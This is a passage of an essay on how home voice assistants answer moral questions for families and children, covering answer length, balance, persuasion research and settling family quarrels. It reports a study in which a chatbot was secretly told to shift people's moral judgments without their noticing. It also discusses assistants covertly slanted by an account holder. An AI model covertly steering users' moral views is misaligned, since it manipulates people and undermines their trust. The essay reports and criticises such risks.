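In both countries, both kinds of claim led children to judge mibbing more acceptable. Neither persuaded the 180 adults who took part. "I get to decide" was less effective with older children than with younger ones.

Li's result and the older view may both be right, because nobody knows what mibbing is. Children also cry at injections, so an adult's opinion could be useful evidence that mibbing is something similar. Hitting is different, since a four-year-old has probably been hit and doesn't need an adult to say whether it hurts. It may be hard to change children's judgments about acts they know, but easy to sway them about unfamiliar ones. For a child who has never connected sausages with pigs, eating animals is more like mibbing than hitting.

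The claim about Devon's toy was a bad reason, but it swayed children anyway, which should worry people who want assistants to give plain answers with reasons. Giving a six-year-old a reason is still better than only giving orders, because the child can repeat the reason to a parent, who can argue with it. But the assistant's maker can't count on the child to notice a bad reason. Li's stories featured a human adult, and a child might give less weight to a voice assistant that claimed the right to decide, or might not notice the difference.

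In another experiment by Li, 261 children aged four to six compared two people, one who had thought a question through herself and one who had relied on what somebody told her. For some children, the question was whether an action such as pushing was right or wrong, and for the rest it was what was hidden in a container. American children considered these equally good ways to know, while Chinese children preferred the independent thinker on both kinds of question. Adults in both countries thought relying on others was the worse basis for a moral judgment, but not for a factual one. Many young American children would therefore probably see nothing wrong with basing a moral judgment on what Alexa said.

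### What to expect at each age

Children under about six are probably the most open to a speaker's moral claims. They prefer the assistant as a source of facts and attribute more of a mind to it than older children do, and a weak reason from an adult can change their view of an unfamiliar act. This strengthens the case for telling a five-year-old plainly not to hit back, and leaving self-defence for later.

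A balanced answer may also confuse children. Confer, Schleihauf and Engelmann asked children and adults whether people could change their beliefs. Both groups tended to think people could not change moral beliefs, and young children saw these beliefs as more fixed than adults did. A five-year-old who is sure that hurting animals is wrong may find it strange to hear that other people sincerely think it is sometimes all right.

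Six- and seven-year-olds are harder to predict. Haber and colleagues found six-year-olds shifting towards the teacher, while Li and colleagues found that six-year-olds trusted the assistant more than younger children did. They still tend to believe whoever sounds surest, and a speaker's synthetic voice sounds as sure about the ethics of eating meat as it does about the capital of France. A parent who disagrees with the speaker would do well to say so plainly, because the child may not notice a disapproving look.

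From about age eight, children seem better able to handle a careful answer. They can take hesitation over a moral dilemma as thoughtfulness, and accept that a speaker can't predict the future. They may also combine conflicting answers. *Children begin weighing confidence in others' opinions by age 8, study suggests* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which children of about this age settled on an answer in between when two equally confident people disagreed. This is a sensible way to estimate a quantity, but a nine-year-old whose father says to hit back and whose speaker says never to hit anyone might use it to conclude that a gentle punch is acceptable.

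There is much less evidence about teenagers. The oldest children in the health study were 14, and most of the other experiments included only much younger children, so this research doesn't show how much a speaker's opinion on right and wrong would influence a fifteen-year-old.

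## What a short spoken answer can carry

Listeners can use only the part of a smart speaker's answer that they take in and remember. Someone reading about the ethics of meat can skip a paragraph, slow down for a hard one and return to an earlier argument. A listener has to take the words in order and at the speaker's pace, often while cooking.

A spoken answer also can't put the important phrase in bold. Ji, Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues (2024), who study how people search by voice, explain that listeners hold what they hear in working memory before making sense of it. A spoken answer therefore can't usefully contain more than they can hold. Ji and colleagues cite research in which sighted people recalled less when they could only listen. The effort of following speech also leaves less attention for judging it. Most people with visual impairments are better at understanding by ear.

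An assistant speaking at 150 words a minute, a comfortable speed for spoken English, says 2.5 words a second. The table shows how many words fit in an answer at that speed, a slower one and a faster one.

| Speaking rate | 10 seconds | 20 seconds | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 words a minute | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 150 words a minute | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| 180 words a minute | 30 | 60 | 90 |

Ji and colleagues suggest that the voice slow down on controversial subjects, so that people have time to consider each side. This is sensible, but slowing from 150 words a minute to 120 cuts a 20-second answer from 50 words to 40, and stating one view takes about ten words. Making the answer longer doesn't help much, because people at a dinner table will probably be talking over it after 30 seconds.

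### One answer in place of many

Search engines first listed sources, then learned to recommend a single one, and now often give an answer taken from it. Users seem to like this, but Potthast, Hagen and Stein argue in *The dilemma of the direct answer* (2021) that its drawbacks are greater than one might expect. *Conversational Search* (2020), a research seminar report, summarises a talk Potthast gave on the problem. A direct answer meets a possibly complex need with one reply and no further exchange. The user gains speed and convenience, but risks accepting an error and considers fewer possibilities before deciding. Potthast added that voice-only systems usually don't even convey that other answers exist.

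Someone who types "Is it wrong to eat animals?" into a search engine will see several titles and realise that people disagree, even without clicking a link. A listener gets no such hint from a smart speaker that replies "Most people think it's fine." A balanced answer is better, but "some say" followed by "others say" can sound like a complete list of views. Potthast was speaking before language models ran home assistants. A newer assistant can discuss the subject for as long as anyone likes, but the listener still has to know there is more to ask about.

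Reading out several search results is a poor way to give a balanced spoken answer. *Presenting Web Search Results over a Speech-Only Channel with Minimal Cognitive Load* compared a single reply drawn from one source, a single reply drawn from several, and a question-and-answer exchange that used one source. People preferred the two single-source versions and rated them about the same. This suggests that people want one connected reply rather than, say, a vegan charity's opinion on eating meat followed by a farmers' union's. Such a reply can still be balanced, because one source can describe several views.

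*Argument Search with Voice Assistants*, a thesis on helping people compare arguments by voice, used a survey and an experiment in which a person secretly played the part of the machine. It concluded that a conversational search tool could be a helpful assistant but would need additions to satisfy a broader audience.

### Eating animals in 75, 50 and 25 words

Suppose a voice that the assistant doesn't recognise asks at dinner, "Is it wrong to eat animals?", and the maker wants a balanced answer. With 75 words, or 30 seconds, the assistant could say:

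"People disagree about this. Some say it's wrong, because animals can suffer and most people could eat well without meat. Others say it's all right, because people matter more than animals, or because their religion allows it. Many in between think it depends on how the animals lived and died, and on what else there is to eat. Nearly everyone agrees we shouldn't be cruel to animals. Shall I say more about any of that?"

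With 50 words, or 20 seconds:

"People disagree about this. Some say it's wrong, because animals can suffer and most people could eat well without meat. Others say it's all right, because people matter more than animals. Many think it depends on how the animals lived and died. Shall I say more about any of that?"

With 25 words, or 10 seconds:

"People disagree. Some say it's wrong because animals can suffer. Others say it's all right because people matter more than animals. Want to hear more?"

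Cutting the answer from 75 words to 50 removes religion, the reason many families would give first. It also removes the point about what other food is available and the claim about cruelty, which is the only one nearly everyone accepts. A seven-year-old probably needs the claim about cruelty more than the middle view, so an assistant that expects a child to be listening might keep that claim and drop the middle view.

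Cutting the answer to 25 words does more damage because it drops the premise that most people can eat well without meat. The case against meat depends partly on that premise, since few would condemn someone whose only alternative was starving. Without it, the argument sounds weaker than it is. The 25-word answer also omits the middle view, so a guest who eats only free-range chicken doesn't hear their own position.

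Shortening the answer also changed how many words each view got.

| Part of the answer | 75-word version | 50-word version | 25-word version |
|---|---|---|---|
| It's wrong | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| It's all right | 17 | 11 | 11 |
| It depends | 21 | 11 | 0 |
| Avoiding cruelty | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Opening and offer to say more | 12 | 12 | 6 |

Critics of eating meat get more time than its defenders in the 50-word answer, but less in the 25-word answer. Each cut seemed reasonable at the time, and neither was meant to favour a side.

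### Does it matter who goes first, or who gets longer?

People worry about the order of search results because users pay most attention to the top ones. In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) tested whether order alone changes minds. They recruited people with mild opinions on one of five debated topics and showed them ten search results, with equal numbers for and against. The order favoured one side to three degrees. Most people changed their attitude, but the order made no difference to how much. In exploratory analyses, people seemed to move towards whichever view was more common among the results they examined.

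If speech works the same way, a maker should worry more about giving the two sides unequal time than about which side comes first. The balanced answer suggested earlier for abortion is uneven, with 29 words for the view that abortion isn't wrong and 14 for the view that it is. Dropping the clause about early pregnancy would cut the 29 words to 17, but it would also remove an argument that many defenders of abortion rely on.

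The order in which an assistant presents two sides may matter more in speech than on a page. In the experiment by Draws and colleagues, people could look at the results in any order and return to them. Ji and colleagues suggest that a sighted listener might process only the first few sentences and base their conclusion on those. A simple precaution is to choose at random which side the assistant presents first. Over millions of requests, this gives neither side an advantage, but the order could still influence a child who asks only once.

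Equal time doesn't guarantee equal attention either. According to Ji and colleagues, information that conflicts with a listener's beliefs takes more effort to process, and some of it may never be processed. So a contented meat-eater and a new vegetarian could hear the same 20-second answer and each remember the half they already agreed with.

### What happened when people listened to podcasts

In *From SERPs to Sound* (a SERP is a search engine results page), Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested how audio affects opinions on controversial subjects. They analysed responses from 483 American adults, each of whom considered one of six statements, such as "Abortion should be legal" or "Obesity is a disease". Everyone looked at a page of search results and listened to a podcast that Google's NotebookLM had made from the same sources, and about half began with the podcast. The results and podcast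 both supported the statement for some participants, both opposed it for others, and were both balanced for the rest. Participants rated their agreement with the statement on a seven-point scale at the start, after the first format and after the second.

About 41% of participants kept the same attitude. Another 25% held their original view more strongly, 17% held it less strongly and 17% switched sides. On the three more controversial topics, including abortion, 45.5% stayed the same, compared with 37.5% on the milder ones. Every participant received some information, so the study can't show how many would have changed their rating just from being asked three times.

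In the study by Wang and colleagues, the share of participants whose attitudes changed was almost identical whether they started with the podcast (58%) or the search results (59%). Wang and colleagues report that attitudes changed more when the podcast came first, but the difference they cite is in the attitudes participants reported before seeing or hearing anything.

People who began with a supportive podcast moved 0.64 points further towards the statement while listening than people who began with a balanced one. People who read opposing search results and then heard an opposing podcast moved 0.51 points further against the statement during the podcast than people who got balanced material. When people's views were measured after reading search results, none of the four comparisons between one-sided and balanced material was statistically significant.

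One-sided audio may therefore be harder to resist than a one-sided page. But this pattern rests on two significant results out of eight, which could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison that found no significant difference between podcasts and search pages.

Listening to a podcast is also very different from hearing a reply in a kitchen. In these podcasts, a woman's and a man's voice discussed the subject at length. The participants had chosen to take part and could earn a small bonus for answering questions about the content, so they had a reason to pay attention. A smart speaker's reply lasts perhaps 20 seconds, uses one voice, and also reaches people who didn't ask for it. One such reply probably persuades less than a podcast, but it has much less room for the other side, and a family may hear hundreds of replies from the same speaker.

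### What a word limit does to a model's answer

A model that has to be brief must choose which arguments to keep. The Washington Post's test of political questions and a repeat of that test suggest that a 30-word limit can make a model's answers more one-sided, though it doesn't have to. These tests counted which side's arguments appeared, but a maker of a home assistant also needs to know whether a word limit changes the model's moral verdict.

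Shortening the answer about hitting a brother back from "No, not to get even" to "No" also rules out self-defence, which some parents allow. A model keeping its answers short could easily drop "not to get even", because the answer still makes sense without it.

A maker could test whether shorter answers change the verdict or drop its conditions by asking the same moral question with limits of 25, 50 and 75 words and with no limit. If a condition doesn't fit, the assistant should speak for a few more seconds rather than give a simpler verdict. Amazon would have particular reason to test the Brief style of Alexa+ this way, since a household that chose it for timers and weather reports hasn't asked for blunter moral judgments.

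Directive answers generally lose less than balanced ones when shortened, because they have only one case to state and can put the urgent part first. "Don't hit him. Go and tell a grown-up" takes about three seconds to say, and a furious six-year-old who stops listening after that will still have heard the most important part.

### A short answer with an offer to say more

The simplest remedy is to keep the answer short and let people ask for the rest, but the assistant has to mention that there is more. *Conversational User Interfaces for Blind Knowledge Workers* (2020) explains, drawing on earlier research, that speech interfaces hide their functions much as a command line does. A new user may not know that a printer can print on both sides, because no button shows it. Similarly, a person who hears two views about eating animals has no sign that the assistant could describe a third.

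"Want to hear more?" uses 4 of the 25 words in the shortest answer without indicating what was left out. "There are other views" is the same length and more informative, though less inviting. On an Echo with Follow Up Mode turned on, anyone can then ask about those views straight away, so the second wording is probably better.

People may also use the offer mainly to hear more of what they already think. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) had 115 people research a controversial topic, such as universal health care, before writing a short essay. Some used a conventional search engine and others a chatbot, and both drew on the same 47 documents, roughly balanced between the two sides. People asked more one-sided questions when they used the chatbot, although their attitudes did not change significantly. In a second experiment, with 213 people, they asked even more one-sided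 questions when the chatbot shared their opinion.

These were typed conversations between one person and a machine. In a shared room, other people may partly correct the problem. If a teenager asks for more reasons not to eat meat, her grandfather can ask for the counterarguments. When she is alone in the kitchen, nobody else can ask, so the assistant could answer her question fully and finish with a sentence such as "Defenders of eating meat have a reply to that, if you want it." This lets her choose whether to hear the other side.

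### Asking a question back

Search engines handle ambiguous requests by showing a mix of results and letting the user pick. Hamed Zamani of Microsoft, another speaker at the seminar covered by *Conversational Search*, said that this doesn't work on voice-only devices, and highlighted clarifying questions as a research problem for them. Someone who asks whether it's wrong to eat animals might be wondering about factory farms, religion or what to eat that night. A clarifying question lets the assistant use its short answer to address what the person wants to know.

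Asking a clarifying question also takes time. "Do you mean whether animals suffer, or whether your family should eat them?" takes about five seconds to say, and the person must then think and reply before the answer starts. *Challenges in Supporting Exploratory Search through Voice Assistants* (2020) notes that each such exchange makes the conversation significantly longer, but leaves open how much slower it is than tapping a screen. A young child who wanted a yes or no may think the assistant has failed to answer.

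Family dinner is a very social situation, and at a busy table the brother may reply before the sister who asked. *Dagstuhl Seminar 19461 on Conversational Search* (Anand, Cavedon and colleagues, 2020) reports that one of the seminar's working groups thought conversational search might not suit very social situations at all.

Some questions are also unfair for an assistant to ask aloud. *Challenges in Supporting Exploratory Search through Voice Assistants* gives the example of a shopper who has to tell a voice assistant their waist size in public. Answering "Is abortion wrong?" with "Are you asking about your own situation?" would be far worse, because the family could infer something even from a pause. An assistant in a shared home shouldn't ask anything aloud if the honest reply might be private.

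Asking the family a question usually works better after a short answer than instead of one. Once they have heard the main views, "What do you think matters most?" gives them something to talk about, and anyone who only wanted the answer can ignore it.

### Putting the detail on a screen or phone

On a smart display, the assistant can read out 25 words while the screen shows all the main views side by side. People can then reread the views in any order, so it matters less which was spoken first. In the study by Wang and colleagues, 58% of participants preferred having both the podcast and the search results, 24% preferred only the podcast, and 19% preferred only the results. They found the podcasts easier to follow and the search results better for checking claims. But they were adults who had set out to learn about a topic, and someone who is busy cooking may never look at the screen.

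A phone is most useful for the parent who would rather not have an answer about abortion read out in front of a child.

Many smart speakers have no screen, and a screen doesn't help a five-year-old who can't read or a blind grandmother. The grandmother may be better than the rest of the family at following speech, so she should be able to choose the 75-word answer, or a much longer one, as her default.

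If the assistant sends the full answer to a phone but doesn't recognise the speaker's voice, the obvious choice is the account holder's phone. The answer to a fifteen-year-old's question about abortion could then appear on her mother's phone. The assistant should therefore ask where to send the text before sending it, and continue aloud if the speaker would rather not say.

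## When the assistant is asked to settle a family disagreement

A parent who wants to keep an answer from a child can read it on a phone, but people who are already arguing often want everyone in the room to hear the answer. For example, a sister whose brother is holding her phone asks the kitchen speaker whether it is wrong to read someone else's messages. She asks because she wants the speaker to back her up, not because she is curious about the ethics of privacy.

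### Why a reply can work as a ruling

When a smart speaker answers aloud, everyone hears the same words and knows that the others heard them too, so the person it sides with can quote the answer later. An answer on one person's phone is easy to dismiss because the others saw neither the question nor the reply. The speaker also has no obvious stake in the disagreement, so its reply can sound more like a referee's decision than a relative's opinion would.

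The assistant may not detect that a general question is about a family disagreement. If someone asks, "Is it wrong to read someone else's messages?", "Usually, yes" is a reasonable answer. But if the family is arguing about a brother who read his sister's messages, the assistant has also sided against him, and he may have been looking for proof that she was in danger.

A voice assistant's reply can undercut a parent. Suppose a mother has just told her ten-year-old daughter to invite a cousin to her birthday party, because leaving the cousin out would be unkind. The girl asks the assistant, "Do I have to invite someone I don't like?" and it tells her that she can choose her own guests. The assistant did not pick up the mother's instruction because she spoke before the wake word. But the mother must now either back down or contradict the assistant in front of her daughter. Another adult who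 disagreed with the mother could have waited to tell her until the girl left the room.

### What researchers heard around older speakers

*Voice Interfaces in Everyday Life* (Porcheron, Fischer and colleagues, 2018) contains the most detailed record of household talk around a smart speaker. The researchers gave an Amazon Echo to three couples and to two families that each had two parents and two children, for about a month. A separate recorder saved the minute before each "Alexa" and at least a minute after it, producing more than six hours of audio with over 880 requests.

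The published extracts come from one family, whom the researchers call the Kents. At dinner on Mother's Day, the mother says she would like to play a music quiz on the Echo, and her son objects. The disagreement is about using the Echo, and the father, rather than the device, settles it by pointing out what day it is.

A few minutes later, the daughter starts telling the Echo to resume some music. Her mother says "no hold on a minute", but the girl carries on with her request and laughs when the music starts. Nothing important is at stake, but the device carries out a child's request just after her parent has told her to wait.

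*Examining Amazon Echo use in the home* (Horizon CDT, 2018), Porcheron's plainer account of the research, describes how other people often fell silent during a request and for a few seconds afterwards. This habit would mean that people listened unusually closely to a moral answer. People also used the short gap after "Alexa" to approve or reject what somebody was about to ask. Follow Up Mode would remove that gap and the chance to object. Because the Echo mainly picks up the loudest voice, the person who shouts may decide how the question is worded.

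In *Parenting with Alexa*, Beneteau, Boone and colleagues (2020) studied 10 families with children for four weeks after each got a smart speaker. They interviewed each family before and after, and recorded parents and children using the device. The speaker occasionally caused conflict but also encouraged communication, and parents used it to support their own aims.

In *Parenting with Alexa While the Family is at Home*, Beneteau describes a child who used the speaker's random number generator to help decide when to start an activity. This is the closest example in these studies to an assistant settling a disagreement, and it worked like a coin toss. Some participants also felt that their children listened to Alexa more than to family members when following directions, though Beneteau warns that this may have been due to novelty.

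*Is Alexa getting between you and your partner?*, in the Ponemon Sullivan Report, describes another study in which parents said their young children fought over talking to Alexa. The children cancelled each other's music and used the device to insult each other.

No family in these accounts asked a smart speaker which of them was morally right. This is weak evidence about what families do now, because the older assistants could not have followed a quarrel well enough to judge it.

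### Language models join the argument

Zhang et al. (2025) interviewed 12 families about their use of chatbots such as ChatGPT. They open with an imagined family debate in which a parent says, "Let's ask ChatGPT to settle this!", and write that such scenes are becoming more common. A chatbot can look up the answer to a dispute about the rules of a card game, but not to one about whether a teenager owes her grandfather an apology.

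Some people now tell their home speakers things that are relevant to family arguments. Axios' *AI moves into family life* (2026) summarises a magazine profile of an Ohio mother who confided in an increasingly conversational Alexa, while one of her teenage daughters regularly talked to ChatGPT. If an assistant remembers such conversations, it may already have a record of one person's side when somebody asks it to settle an argument, which would make it a poor judge even if it was designed to be fair.

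Chandra and Navneet (2025), in *Plural Voices, Single Agent*, set out to build one assistant that could handle competing requests within a household. In their interviews, a child who had wanted to help plan a film night complained that "the AI only listened to my dad and ignored my ideas". An adult said the assistant always answered their wife first when everyone asked at once. An older person could not see why it had helped a grandson with a game instead of giving a medication reminder. So people already suspect assistants of taking sides over ordinary tasks, and they would probably be quicker to suspect it in a moral dispute.

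Chandra and Navneet also held a two-hour online workshop with 12 people, at which the children stressed fair turn-taking. Then 36 people from three families tried the resulting app and gave it an average of 4.2 out of 5. In one test, the researchers had four members of a family type conflicting requests at midnight, with the child asking for noisy play and an older person asking for rest. Chandra and Navneet report that the app satisfied everyone, but the family was only acting out a disagreement.

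The rest of the evidence comes from models. A Microsoft language model generated more than 100,000 invented household entries, and another language model graded the assistant's answers. If the grader's output was missing or malformed, a deliberately generous formula supplied a score. Chandra and Navneet admit that this could hide serious failures. Their paper also gives two different sets of headline results, with a fairness score of 90% against 85% for a rival design in one place and 82% against 61% in another. These tests can't show that an assistant would calm a real family.

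The conflicts in the project were also mostly practical, over things like noise, lighting and whose request comes first. A family can compromise on lighting by dimming the lamp halfway, but no similar compromise is available to two parents who disagree about whether God requires their son to fast.

### How far AI advice moves adults

Experiments suggest that many adults do not ignore an AI's moral advice, which makes a spoken verdict matter more. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) used two versions of the trolley problem. In one, a person can switch a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice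 one life to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it.

They then showed each of 1,851 Americans one of these answers and asked for their own judgment. The analysis covers the 767 who correctly identified the adviser and the advice. Their judgments moved towards the advice, enough to reverse the majority view on pushing the stranger. Telling people that the adviser was a chatbot made almost no difference. Yet 80% said they would have judged the same way without any advice. Someone who changes sides at dinner after hearing a voice assistant's answer may therefore sincerely deny that it influenced them.

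That experiment was in writing and measured opinions only once. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), a study from Kobe University, presented 130 younger and older adults with ChatGPT's arguments against their initial judgments. More than 30% reversed their judgment in each dilemma. General trust in AI did not predict who would change, so a sceptical grandfather may be swayed too.

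Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested whether such changes last. They set up one version of GPT-4o to reason from moral rules and another to reason from overall consequences. In their first experiment, 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with one version or the other, and their own judgments shifted towards that version's kind of reasoning. Immediately afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how much they relied on rules and by 0.98 in how much they relied on consequences. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. However, the effect followed a long session of dilemmas, and people faced the same 20 each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers.

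Only one of these experiments clearly used voice, and in that one only the participants spoke. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people, mostly young adults in Hong Kong, rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then spoke aloud to a chatbot, which replied in text so that its tone of voice would not affect the results. For half the acts, the researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to change the person's rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above the midpoint of five and for strictness if it was below. The table gives the average ratings, from 1 (not immoral) to 9, for the 26 people who had conversations of every kind and returned two weeks later.

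| What the chatbot did | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient view | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Talked about something other than morality | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Ratings moved towards the middle after both kinds of argument, but extreme ratings tend to do this anyway when people rate something twice. The neutral conversations are a weak check on this because their ratings started near the middle on average. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. They also conclude that participants did not notice the persuasion, because participants found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. This evidence is indirect, since people can notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still like it.

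Nobody in these experiments had to answer in front of a relative who disagreed. *Robots in the moral loop*, which tested written advice on military cadets, notes that spoken advice might have different effects. At home, the person the assistant contradicts may refuse to back down because the others are watching, and the person it supports may become more certain. Either effect could make the quarrel worse without changing anyone's mind, and none of these experiments would have detected it.

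The assistant's verdict can also change from one model to the next. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, put the trolley problem to two OpenAI models 1,000 times each, asking for a yes or no. GPT-4o said to pull the lever 41.5% of the time and not to pull it 30.7% of the time, and mostly avoided a clear answer in the rest. The newer o1-mini said to pull it 99.2% of the time. Both models are now old, but makers still update the models behind their assistants, so a couple could reopen an argument a month later and get the opposite answer, with no sign that anything had changed.

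### One quarrel, three replies

A grandfather has spent the afternoon making lamb stew. His fifteen-year-old granddaughter, who gave up meat last week, won't eat it. He thinks it's rude to refuse a meal someone has cooked for you, and she thinks nobody should have to eat an animal to be polite. Her father has told her to eat it just this once, but her mother has said she doesn't have to.

Whoever asks the assistant first can largely determine the result by how they frame the question. The natural answer is yes if the girl asks, "Is it wrong to make someone eat meat?", and "it can be" if her grandfather asks, "Is it rude to refuse a meal someone cooked for you?" Both answers are reasonable, but each seems to support the person who asked. Giving the assistant the whole story may not be enough to prevent this. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests in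 which four models' verdicts on the same conflict stayed fairly steady under superficial changes but were highly sensitive to whose point of view the story took.

*A verdict.* Suppose the girl explains the quarrel and asks who is right. The assistant could reply, "You don't have to eat it. What you eat is your decision. But he cooked for you, so thank him and be kind about it." This takes about ten seconds, many people would think it good advice, and it may even end the argument. But the assistant has also overruled her father at the table and told her grandfather, in front of his family, that he has lost, before he had a chance to mention that the recipe was his late wife's.

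The assistant could restate each person's reasons by saying, "You think it's wrong to eat an animal just to be polite. Your grandfather spent the afternoon cooking, and to him, saying no is ungrateful. Is that fair to both of you?" Krügel and colleagues similarly recommend that chatbots decline to take a moral stance and ideally give arguments on both sides. The closing question lets the grandfather correct a summary based on what his grandchild said. People may accept this kind of reply, since the adults surveyed by Stray and colleagues mostly approved of typed answers that gave both sides. But unless the grandfather has spoken to the assistant, it has to guess at his reasons, and a wrong guess read aloud could easily start a second argument.

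The assistant could ask family members to explain themselves to each other: "I've only heard one of you. Could you each tell the other what matters most to you about this meal?" This takes eight seconds to say and doesn't require knowing who is present or what they believe. It also fits Porcheron and colleagues' advice that designers ask whether a response is a dead end and what people could do with it next. A verdict leaves the family little to do except accept or fight it. This question might bring out the story about the recipe, but it might also irritate a teenager who has already explained herself twice and wanted somebody to agree with her.

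In this quarrel, the assistant had best begin by asking questions, because it knows so little and both people can speak for themselves. If they want more help, it can restate what each has said, which is safer than guessing. It should leave the verdict on eating lamb to them, but it can settle factual disputes, such as whether vegetables cooked in lamb stock count as vegetarian. Nobody appears to have tried these three replies on real families, so this ranking is inferred from the experiments above.

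The ranking changes when one person is hurting or frightening another. If a boy has locked his little sister outside in the cold to teach her a lesson, the assistant should say, "Let her in now." Inviting her to explain her feelings to him would be cruel, and restating his reasons would make them sound respectable. Likewise, if a woman's partner takes her phone every night to check her messages, the assistant should not call that a difference of opinion. Declining to judge favours whoever has more power in the home, so the assistant needs to be willing to take a side on settled questions even when it has heard from only one person. It can do so conditionally, for example by saying, "If he takes your phone to control who you talk to, that's wrong," which doesn't depend on her account being complete.

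### When the parents disagree

Sending a child's question back to the family assumes the family has an answer. Suppose one parent is a practising Catholic and the other an atheist, and their eight-year-old asks the smart speaker, "Is it wrong to skip church?" Answering yes or no sides with one parent, while saying "Ask your parents" sends the child back into the argument, perhaps to carry messages between them.

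The assistant could say, "Many religious people think going to church is a duty, and other people don't. Two people who love each other can disagree about it. You could ask each of your parents why it does or doesn't matter to them." The child can learn from this that the disagreement is nobody's fault, which may be what an eight-year-old most needs to hear. The assistant should give this answer whether or not it knows the parents' views. Saying "Your dad doesn't believe in God" might reveal something that the father had told it privately and the parents had agreed not to discuss yet.

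If the parents themselves ask the assistant to decide whether their child should go to church, it has even less reason to do so. They can reach a compromise that a general answer wouldn't include, such as going at Christmas and Easter, and they have to live with whatever they choose. The assistant could help by asking what each of them would find hardest to give up.

### Whose values should the speaker follow?

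In each household that Porcheron and colleagues studied, the Echo ran on one member's Amazon account, although anybody could talk to it. That arrangement is still normal, and it gives one person control of the settings. Parents may use that control for their children's benefit, but the same reasoning does not apply to a spouse, a grandparent or a housemate.

Suppose two adults share a flat. One is vegan, owns the account and has told the assistant to argue as a committed vegan would. When the other asks, "Is it wrong to keep meat in a shared fridge?", the assistant confidently says yes. The second housemate assumes this is the assistant's ordinary view and has no way to know that the first told it which side to argue.

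The vegan may be entitled to decide what her speaker says, since she owns it and could unplug it, just as a host can refuse to discuss politics at dinner. But the host does this openly, and the guests remain free to think what they like. If the vegan secretly sets the speaker to favour her side, her flatmates may rely on its answers without knowing she has slanted them.

An account holder should control settings that don't change the content of a moral answer, such as volume, length and which subjects the assistant won't discuss aloud. The assistant can also answer from a religious or philosophical perspective that the household has chosen, as long as it names that perspective each time, for example by saying "From a Catholic point of view", so that visitors know where the answer comes from. When two adults in the home disagree, the assistant should drop the perspective unless both ask for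 it.

People in the study by Chandra and Navneet suggested other ways to make favouritism visible. One wanted a log showing whom the assistant had helped first, and another wanted the assistant to explain its choice. For moral questions, the assistant could simply let anyone ask, "Has somebody told you how to answer this?" and reply honestly. It could confirm that a setting was on without revealing who had chosen it, though in a flat with two people, the other person would soon work it out.

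An assistant's settings are also easier to disclose than its memory. An assistant that has heard one housemate complain about the other for months may favor the one who complained without being told to, much as some chatbots' answers on abortion shifted with the politics a user had revealed. In a quarrel, the safest rule is for the assistant to use only what the people present have said during that conversation, though it would lose some useful background. A friend who knew both housemates well might use that background to give better advice, but would also know when not to get involved.
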